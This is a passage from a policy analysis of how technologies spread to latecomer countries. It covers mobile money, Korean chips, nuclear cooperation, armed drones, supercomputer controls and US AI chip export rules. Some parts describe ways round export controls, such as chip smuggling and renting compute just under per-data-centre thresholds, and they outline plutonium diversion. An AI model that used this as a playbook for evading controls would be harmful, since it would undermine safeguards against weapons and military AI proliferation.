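Governments that build on downloaded models can start soon after a foreign release, but an early start with past technologies did not guarantee wide use. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

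### Earlier arrival and shallower use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured timing and depth of use separately, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The amount of a technology that a country uses, such as its number of telephone lines, usually rises steeply at first and then more slowly. The curves for different countries have roughly the same shape but different positions. If a country's curve lies further to the right, the technology arrived there later. If it lies lower, the country uses less of the technology, even in the long run. A simplified version of the equation is:

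y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount used in year t, τ (tau) is the year of invention and D is the lag before the technology arrived. The height of the curve, b₁, gives the depth of use after adjusting for income and other factors. The last term adds b₃/(t − τ − D) to the growth rate. This addition is ten times as large five years after arrival as it is 50 years after. Researchers can therefore estimate when a technology arrived from how quickly its growth is slowing, if the data cover the early years. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

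Their trend lines give these typical values for Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and for the rest of the world:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Depth of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from about four decades to under four years, while the difference in use grew. There are exceptions to this trend, such as the gap in use being wider for cars than for the newer internet. Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, the trends in arrival and use account for about three-quarters of that widening. Late arrival mattered a good deal in the nineteenth century, and lower use explains the divergence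 in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged.

Free model weights shorten the delay before AI reaches a country, a delay that was already fairly short for other recent technologies, but they do much less to widen its use there. A single working copy can be enough for misuse, while most of the benefits require wide use. If AI follows the older pattern, latecomer states will face the dangers soon after a release but wait much longer for most of the benefits.

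Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found a more hopeful trend when they extended the data to 31 technologies. Developing economies were catching up in depth of use of technologies invented after 1990, and the average lag for 4G mobile networks was only two years. However, the only technologies in this group were 2G, 3G and 4G. The data for these networks also measure availability more than use, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who can't afford a phone.

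### Mobile money in Kenya

Kenya is the best-known case of leapfrogging in the use of technology. Most Kenyans had never had a landline when they got a mobile phone, and many then used the phone to send money without having had a bank account. The phone company Safaricom launched its money-transfer service, M-Pesa, in March 2007, when the country had only about 1,000 cash machines. A customer hands cash to a local agent, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer then sends the money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent.

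Suri and Jack (2016) report in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that in 96 per cent of Kenyan households, at least one person came to use mobile money. By then the country had 110,000 agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines. The service needed those agents as much as phones, because most customers still earned and spent cash. It also needed permission from the central bank, which let a phone company run it without a banking licence. A British aid programme helped pay for its development. The designers expected to offer small loans, but found that customers mainly wanted to send money.

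In South Africa, two large phone companies closed their mobile money services because costs were high and many people already had bank accounts. This fits Brezis and colleagues' theory that a new technology has less appeal where people already have a good older one.

Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa, a mobile-money service, lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 per cent of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. They surveyed households from 2008 to 2014 and compared those that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that gained few. Each additional agent was associated with 1.2 per cent higher spending per person in 2014, or 3.1 per cent in households headed by women. They calculated the 194,000 figure by applying such estimates to the whole country.

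Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the estimate. They argue that the study leaves out the many small businesses that fail, the trade new businesses take from existing ones, and the debts people run up through phone loans. They also say that the study has no control group and that agents may simply have opened where people were getting richer.

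Suri and Jack's study did not assign agents at random, but households that gained few agents still provide a comparison. They compared households by the number of agents nearby rather than by whether they used M-Pesa, so losses to neighbouring traders should already reduce the measured benefit. They found little sign that early agents had gone to wealthier areas. But Gubbins (2017) points out in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* that agent numbers grew faster where more people already had bank accounts.

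Gubbins also raises a more serious problem, which is that Suri and Jack found no overall effect of having more agents when they looked at how each household's spending changed between 2008 and 2014. Households headed by women gained, while those headed by men did slightly worse, so M-Pesa may partly have moved money from one group to the other. The sample also contained too many town dwellers, and more than a third of the households outside Nairobi dropped out. The figure of 194,000 is therefore very uncertain.

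There is better evidence that mobile money helps people through bad times. *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* describes a randomised trial in villages in Mozambique that had never had the service. Households received more money from relatives and were better off, particularly after floods, although more people moved away and farming declined. *Long-term impacts of mobile money on expenditure, poverty, and inequality in Tanzania* (Abiona, Nnaji and colleagues, 2026) found that access to mobile money raised spending and reduced poverty during droughts.

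### Memory chips in South Korea

Kenyans benefited from using phones designed abroad. South Korea did something harder with DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's data while it is working. It learned to make them better than the countries it had learned from.

Samsung had made only fairly simple chips before it committed to DRAM in 1983. It licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from the American company Micron and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It imported the production equipment and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chip companies. By the end of that year it had a working chip, about four years after the leaders. The management scholar Linsu Kim describes in his 1997 book *Imitation to Innovation* how the lag shrank with each generation, to roughly two years for the 256-kilobit chip and one year for the one-megabit chip. By 1992 Samsung was among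 the first with a 64-megabit chip and was the world's largest maker of DRAM.

The Korean government steered cheap credit to the large industrial groups that made chips. From 1986 it also paid more than half the cost of a joint research project on the four-megabit chip. This support mattered because DRAM prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Samsung lost money on chips for several years while profits from its other businesses kept it going. Korean companies were also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan raised the price of Japanese chips just as Korean ones were becoming good enough to replace them.

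Samsung's Korean rivals had the same government behind them but did less well. In 1999 LG gave up its memory business to Hyundai's chip company, which creditors had to rescue soon afterwards.

Samsung could catch up because it bought designs and training as well as finished products. A downloaded model is more like an imported chip than a licensed design. Published research findings are closer to what Samsung bought from Micron. South Korea's A.X K2 team, for example, used findings from Kimi's developers. But such findings can't replace the experienced engineers Samsung also hired.

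### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit founded in 2005, hoped that cheap laptops would let children in poor countries learn by themselves, even where schools were weak. Peru, its largest customer, bought more than 800,000 laptops.

Julián Cristia and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial of 319 rural primary schools. In the schools that received laptops, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, so availability was no longer a problem. After 15 months, their pupils did no better in mathematics or language than those in the other schools, though they showed some gains in general reasoning. *Laptops in the Long Run*, a later study that followed 531 schools for ten years, found no significant effect on academic performance, the share of pupils who finished school or university enrolment. Pupils got better at using computers. Teachers received some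 training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class.

The Peruvian programme provided laptops without changing how teachers taught, whereas teachers led or guided the sessions in the AI tutoring trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria. An AI model can also answer pupils' questions, which the laptops could not. The Peruvian trial is therefore weak evidence about what an AI tutor can do, but good evidence that giving schools a technology does not ensure they will use it well.

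### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more economic power from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has uses throughout the economy, keeps improving and leads to many further inventions. Most of its benefits come when companies in other industries adopt it, which can take decades.

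Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much of science, but the United States spread new machine tools and mass production methods more widely. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so partly to slower adoption of computers across its economy. On this view, training people who can apply any model should matter more to a latecomer than having its own frontier model.

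Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, which would quickly widen a leader's advantage. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could then be decisive in war. A slower country would not have decades to win by spreading the technology more widely.

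Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because neither electricity nor machine tools did the research that improved them. There are only three cases, and each has other explanations, such as the property and banking crisis that preceded Japan's slowdown. Ding's advice is still more useful to most latecomers, since they can train engineers but can't afford to compete at the frontier. If Aschenbrenner is right, following it would still make them richer for a time but do little to protect them from a hostile country with much stronger AI.

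### How AI differs

The case for investing in complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful, applies well to AI. M-Pesa needed agents, and Peru's laptops needed teachers who knew how to teach with them. Model weights, unlike phones or laptops, cost almost nothing to copy, so complements such as chips and trained staff make up a larger share of the total cost of AI.

Countries had decades to prepare for most of the older technologies, though few used the time well. With generative AI, they have months. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States' share of the world's generative AI traffic fell from more than 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent a month later. A model may be out of date before a ministry has finished introducing it. This strengthens the Tony Blair Institute's case for spending on staff and test questions that outlast any one model.

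Companies that made phones and chip equipment earned money from each sale, so they had a reason to keep selling to latecomers. Developers of open-weight models have less reason to keep publishing, and Meta has already withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Samsung went on to design its own chips, which it could afford as a large company with state support. Few latecomers could afford to develop their own frontier models if open-weight releases stopped.

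AI could also provide some of what countries need to make use of it. A capable model can write software, translate training materials and help an inexperienced engineer set up a server, whereas a laptop could not train a teacher or repair a school's network. This might let countries with few specialists use AI more deeply than they used earlier technologies. The same help could also benefit attackers, since they face many of the same practical obstacles.

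## When civilian catch-up spread weapons

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, so a state can import it for one purpose and later use it for the other. Of these technologies, researchers have studied nuclear power most closely. Armed drones and supercomputers came later and are more like open-weight models and imported AI chips.

### The Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 test

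In 1955, Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, which became known as CIRUS. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India promised to use the reactor and its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Canada and the United States each supplied half of the initial uranium fuel. The United States also supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons to keep the reactor's chain reaction going.

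A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb. To get plutonium well suited to weapons, operators remove the fuel early, before unwanted forms build up, and then separate out the plutonium chemically. India opened a plant for this last step, called reprocessing, near the reactor in 1964. An American report from that period, described by IBTimes UK, noted that India was changing the reactor's fuel as often as every six months and concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose. Firstpost reports a later estimate that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, about twice as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained.

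Canada's agreement with India provided for very little inspection. In 1972, Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Schneider, a State Department official, repeated this opinion in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable sent on the day of India's test.

The countries also disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In 1970, the United States told India that it would not consider using plutonium from CIRUS in any nuclear explosive to be peaceful. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. India argued that an explosion could be peaceful, and engineers at the time did hope to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. On 18 May 1974, India set off a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Schneider checked India's earlier public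 statements and found no deception in them.

India's 1974 nuclear test surprised Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, includes an official review which found that intelligence agencies had produced less on the subject in the 20 months before the test. Canada stopped supplying India with fuel and equipment afterwards, but the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier.

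India had able scientists and could probably have made plutonium eventually without CIRUS, the Canadian reactor. But Dhruva, the larger reactor India later designed itself, took ten years to build, so CIRUS probably brought the test forward by several years.

### Three ways to count nuclear help

Many countries imported reactors and never sought a bomb, so India's case can't show how often civilian help leads to weapons. Three political scientists have studied the question statistically. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, and Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that foreign help spreads nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no clear effect of nuclear power. They counted different things:

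| Study | What counts as help or exposure | Period | How CIRUS counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Any agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation | 1950–2000 | As help |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, bomb material, or plants that produce it | 1945–2000 | Not as help |
| Miller | A power reactor in operation or under construction | 1954–2000 | Not at all, because it was a research reactor |

Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. But a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign such agreements, so some of the causation may run the other way.

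Kroenig looked only at "sensitive" help and found 12 recipients. Three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries in the study. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, Kroenig estimated that sensitive help made a country about eight times as likely to acquire weapons in any given period. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, it still made success more than four times as likely.

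Sensitive help often came with people who knew how to use the equipment. When China gave Pakistan technology for enriching uranium in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, metal cylinders that spin at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. Iraq spent the 1980s trying and failing to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges. Kroenig's results therefore fit Gilli and Gilli's argument that tacit knowledge makes complex weapons hard to copy.

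However, the estimate depends heavily on a few judgements because only three recipients succeeded. For example, Kroenig lists Egypt as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980, but also uses Egypt to illustrate what happens to a country that can't find a supplier. Suppliers also tended to help states that shared an enemy with them, and those states may have wanted a bomb more than most. Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries to reduce this problem, but nobody can directly measure how much a government wants a bomb.

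Miller treated each country in each year as one observation, or country-year. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 4 of 780 country-years (0.51 per cent), compared with 11 of 5,418 (0.20 per cent) for other countries. If each country-year is independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 8, so the raw figures are consistent with either no effect or a large one.

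The difference mostly disappeared once Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity. After that adjustment, countries with nuclear energy programmes had about 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, an increase that could easily be due to chance, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Twenty-eight countries with energy programmes never pursued weapons. Of the countries that did, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

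Miller and Fuhrmann disagree in large part because they use different measures. Of the eight countries that Miller counts as pursuing weapons without an energy programme, five (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) signed agreements on nuclear power at some point but never began building a power reactor. These five support Miller's view that energy programmes are not the usual route to weapons, but depending on when they signed, they can also count in Fuhrmann's data as evidence that cooperation is dangerous.

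The three findings can all be roughly true. Training and research reactors may give a state most of the skills it can get from civilian work, and a power station may add little. Direct help with bomb material would then make the largest difference. The total amount of foreign technology an AI latecomer receives is therefore a poor guide to danger, which depends heavily on how close that technology is to the harmful use.

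### Why power reactors came with restraints

Power reactors make plutonium and train engineers, and part of Miller's explanation for why they still had so little effect on the spread of weapons is that they attract attention. Reactors are large, their builders buy from foreign companies, and suppliers usually insist on inspections. In the 1970s, the United States stopped or restricted planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had justified the purchases by pointing to nuclear energy.

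A state that wanted a bomb could often do better by working in secret than by using a civilian energy programme as cover. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor soon to be able to make weapons by the 1990s. Iraq instead worked on enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Israel and North Korea also built their plutonium reactors without civilian cover.

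Energy programmes also make a country easier to punish. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that imports its fuel could lose part of its electricity supply if it were caught building a bomb. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's test and sets common export conditions.

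Miller calls the fear of nuclear energy a partly self-defeating prophecy, because governments that believed it created the controls that weakened the link to weapons. The result is therefore less reassuring for other technologies. It describes reactors under decades of diplomacy and inspection, and is weak evidence of what would have happened if suppliers had sold them without conditions. The controls also developed slowly. American and British officials worried about civilian reactors from the 1940s, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities until 1992.

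### Armed drones after China entered the market

The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in 2001, but for years afterwards sold armed drones to almost no one except Britain. It belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement whose members normally refuse to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China, which was not a member, began offering armed drones to foreign buyers around 2011.

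*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines the spread of armed drones using data from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. By 2019, 18 more countries had acquired them, mostly from China. China's entry into the market made non-democracies in particular more likely to acquire armed drones, which they had little chance of buying from the United States.

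Supply better explains when drones spread than which countries wanted them. In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were also more likely to seek them than governments in between. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that elected leaders want to avoid casualties, while autocrats like a weapon they can control through a few trusted people. Countries also needed some technical capacity.

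American restraint in exporting armed drones kept most governments waiting about a decade for them, though rivals needed some of that time to develop their own. The United States also lost influence over how buyers used their drones. Jordan, for instance, bought Chinese drones after Washington refused to sell it armed ones, then put them up for sale in 2019, so they were evidently not as good as the American ones. In 2020 the United States relaxed its interpretation of the missile agreement, partly because China was winning customers that Washington had turned away.

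Turkey, which also couldn't buy armed American drones, developed the Bayraktar TB2 and became one of the main exporters. The TB2 at first used a Canadian camera to find targets. Canada suspended sales of the camera in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The suspension delayed the manufacturer but did not stop it, because a Turkish company supplied a replacement.

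Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed many Armenian tanks and air-defence vehicles in that war. But in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues argue that this owed much to Armenia's old and poorly coordinated air defences. In Libya and Syria, forces with suitable radar, missiles and jamming equipment shot down many similar drones. Drones seem to have helped most against opponents who could not defend against them. In late 2021, for example, Ethiopia's government used imported drones to help turn back an advance by rebels from Tigray. Its drone strikes also killed civilians.

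The war in Ukraine better shows what happens when a civilian technology is cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. Soldiers attach explosives to small drones that resemble hobby racing models and often cost a few hundred dollars. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At a failure rate of 70 per cent, a crew needs about seven drones for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, which is affordable at a few hundred dollars each.

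Suppliers could not have prevented this by refusing to sell complete weapons, because the motors, batteries and cameras were ordinary consumer goods. Islamic State had already dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. This is the closest parallel to an attacker with a downloaded model, who can also tolerate many failures and needs nobody's permission.

### Money and organisational change

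An army or armed group that can get a weapon cheaply may still use it badly. In the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that adoption of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Money matters less if civilian industry already makes the equipment. Organisations adapt more easily if they spend more on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are too young to have fixed habits.

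Navies needed money and reorganisation to adopt aircraft carriers. Britain invented them, but its navy kept prioritising battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to build fleets around carriers. Most other navies never adopted them. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but less reorganisation, so Horowitz expects them to spread mainly among states that can afford them.

Suicide bombing costs little but changes how a group recruits, trains and justifies its attacks. Newer groups such as Hamas took it up, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long experience with other methods, did not. Horowitz's theory explains this difference better than a theory based on cost alone, though local politics and religion also played a part. An organisation's readiness for change, like Abramovitz's social capability, is hard to measure before seeing whether the organisation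 changed.

A downloaded model costs little to try, so Horowitz's theory predicts that the need for organisational change will be the main obstacle to using it. That favours small groups without established procedures, such as the ransomware gang Papadatos describes, over large institutions such as hospitals. The theory also predicts that armies will differ more in their use of AI than in their access to it.

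### India's answer to the Cray

Supercomputers raised a different problem because they could be used for both weather forecasting and weapons design. In the mid-1980s, India asked to buy one from Cray, the leading American maker, for a research institute in Bangalore. The United States feared that scientists working on nuclear weapons or missiles would use it. After long negotiations, the United States agreed to the sale of a less powerful model for weather forecasting in Delhi, with restrictions on who could use it.

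In 1988 India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years and 300 million rupees, roughly the price of a Cray, to build a supercomputer. The centre presented the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers had connected many ordinary processors that they could buy abroad, whereas Cray's machines relied on a few extremely fast ones. The first PARAM used transputer chips from the British company Inmos, and a later version used Intel chips.

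PARAM was only a partial substitute. Programmers had to divide each problem among the processors, and problems whose parts constantly depend on one another ran far below the machine's theoretical speed. India had also designed the system but not its processors, so it still needed foreign chips. The American refusal was not the only reason India built parallel computers, because its National Aerospace Laboratories had begun building one in 1986.

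The controls did not keep this kind of computing away from weapons scientists either. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built the 1974 device, developed its own parallel computer, ANUPAM, at about the same time as PARAM. The 1974 test had not needed such a computer, since Cray didn't deliver its first supercomputer until 1976. Faster computers can help refine a weapon, but a state can build a simple one without them.

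### Setting a threshold by what others can buy

By the early 1990s, ordinary computers were improving so fast that American officials had to keep revising their definition of a supercomputer. The Clinton administration commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford, published in 1995 as *Building on the Basics*. The study starts from foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable product from a supplier that the state imposing the controls cannot restrict. When they can, an export ban mainly reduces sales by that state's own companies.

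Goodman and colleagues broadened this idea to cover everything that governments could no longer control in practice. A computer becomes hard to control when it is small and cheap, when makers have sold thousands through dealers, and when owners can add processors themselves. The most powerful computer that fits this description sets the lower limit for a control threshold, because controls below that level don't work. The computing power needed for important military tasks sets the upper limit. A threshold makes sense only between these limits, and only while some important tasks still need more computing power than the lower limit.

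They measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. By their estimate, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in mid-1995, and those of about 7,000 would be within two years. New rules in 1996 let American companies sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian customers in countries such as India, China and Russia. The limit for military customers was 2,000.

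The government's definition of a supercomputer had been 195 MTOPS in 1991, and by 2002 the threshold for these countries was 190,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they imply growth of about 87 per cent a year:

(190,000/195)^(1/11) ≈ 1.87

A fixed threshold would therefore have covered ordinary office computers within a few years.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the study for offering too little evidence that the computers were beyond control and for not assessing what countries of concern could do with them. The office also found that few such computers were available from truly foreign suppliers. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market abroad and still had to obey American rules, and the office thought that computers made in Russia, China and India had limited capabilities.

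This criticism weakens the claim that "they can get it anyway". Thousands of American machines in foreign offices show that smuggling is possible, but a buyer who wants a hundred of the newest ones, with repairs and support, may still depend on the maker. However, the new rules relied on sellers to find out who their customers were, and in 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress then required companies to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia.

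### What weights and chips share with these technologies

In each of these cases, the spread of a technology depended on some mixture of scarce materials, inspection, rival suppliers and tacit skill. AI weights and AI chips differ on nearly all of them:

| Obstacle | Where it mattered | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None, because copying is free | The chips themselves are scarce |
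| Inspection | Power reactors | Impractical after a download | Possible in large data centres |
| Few suppliers | Reactor fuel, and armed drones before 2011 | Developers in several countries publish weights | Very few companies make the best chips |
| Tacit skill | Uranium enrichment | Low for running a model, high for training one | Very high for making chips |

Weights most resemble drones, because when one country refuses to supply them, another can sell to the same buyers. They also spread further than the large drones China sold, because anyone can download a published model, while Chinese companies sold those drones mostly to governments. Foreign substitutes are more readily available for weights than they were for supercomputers. When an American company withholds a model, the alternative may be a Chinese one, perhaps several months behind, that the United States has no legal power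 to recall.

Large data centres have more in common with power reactors. Both are expensive, easy to find and dependent on a few foreign suppliers, so the exporting country can attach conditions and check that they are met. If Miller is right about why reactors seldom led to bombs, the American conditions on Gulf data centres could matter more than the number of chips. India's experience with CIRUS shows that a promise of peaceful use achieves little if inspectors can't check it and the two governments disagree about what it means. "Civilian use" of a rented AI cluster could be just as hard to define.

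This comparison works less well for small-scale misuse. No armed group has built a nuclear weapon, partly because it would need material that governments guard. A few dozen chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, too few for any inspection system modelled on reactor inspections to detect. The PARAM engineers also showed that a determined state can connect many weaker processors when it can't buy the best ones, though the result is less efficient.

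A foreign supplier also has less power over a state that no longer needs anything from it. Reactors need new fuel regularly, and military drones need spare parts and missiles. Chips fail or become outdated after some years, so a state that wants to keep up has to buy more. Downloaded weights, as Sharma points out, keep running without their supplier, so the supplier can apply this kind of pressure only through future releases.

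## What chip export controls have changed

The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since October 2022. The controls are weak evidence of what happens when a latecomer loses access to compute. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the first controls, so Chinese developers began to need far more chips just as they lost the right to buy the best ones. The rules also kept changing, and many chips reached Chinese users anyway.

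There is also no good comparison group for China. Companies in France and Japan could freely buy the chips that the controls restrict, but they have not produced models as good as China's. Access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, but we can infer little from this about what China would have done with the same access.

### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises. At first, the controls restricted a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, which calculated as fast as its H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The H800 remained legal to export there until the bureau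 tightened the definition in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries could have bought hardly any. Most other countries would each have had a default limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

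In January 2026 the administration reopened direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. Sales of the H200 to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that exporters must also identify customers' remote users in certain countries.

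The bureau still presumed that it would refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so a Chinese company could hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Kuala Lumpur. It could, however, rent them there, because the bureau had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

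### The rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that exception. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. Because the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, a Beijing company can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

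A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, this is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it has a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000/15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer GB200 combines two Blackwell chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 Blackwell chips reach the threshold.

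The owner or operator of a data centre that buys chips for local customers also needs the licence if the data centre later starts serving Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees. The exemption could be hard to police, since the same chips can also train language models.

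The threshold is high enough to allow a good deal of training. If 760 H100s run for a year (31.5 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they perform:

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is over four times the compute used to train South Korea's A.X K1 and nearly two-thirds of that used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but only a fiftieth of that used for xAI's Grok 4. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough compute in one place to train a frontier model, while still letting it train a respectable one.

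A company might also rent just under the limit at several data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work over a network, so a company could apparently use 700 H100s in each of five unconnected centres. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

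A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with American parents are exempt if monthly reports are filed on the shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

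### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have got round the controls by smuggling chips into China and by using chips abroad. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor source of China's compute or one of its main ones.

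Individual cases show that restricted chips get past the controls, but not how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a Texas company and its owner had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reports that even institutions on American blacklists have obtained Nvidia chips. The blacklists also miss many affiliates of listed companies. A rule extending the lists to affiliates is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

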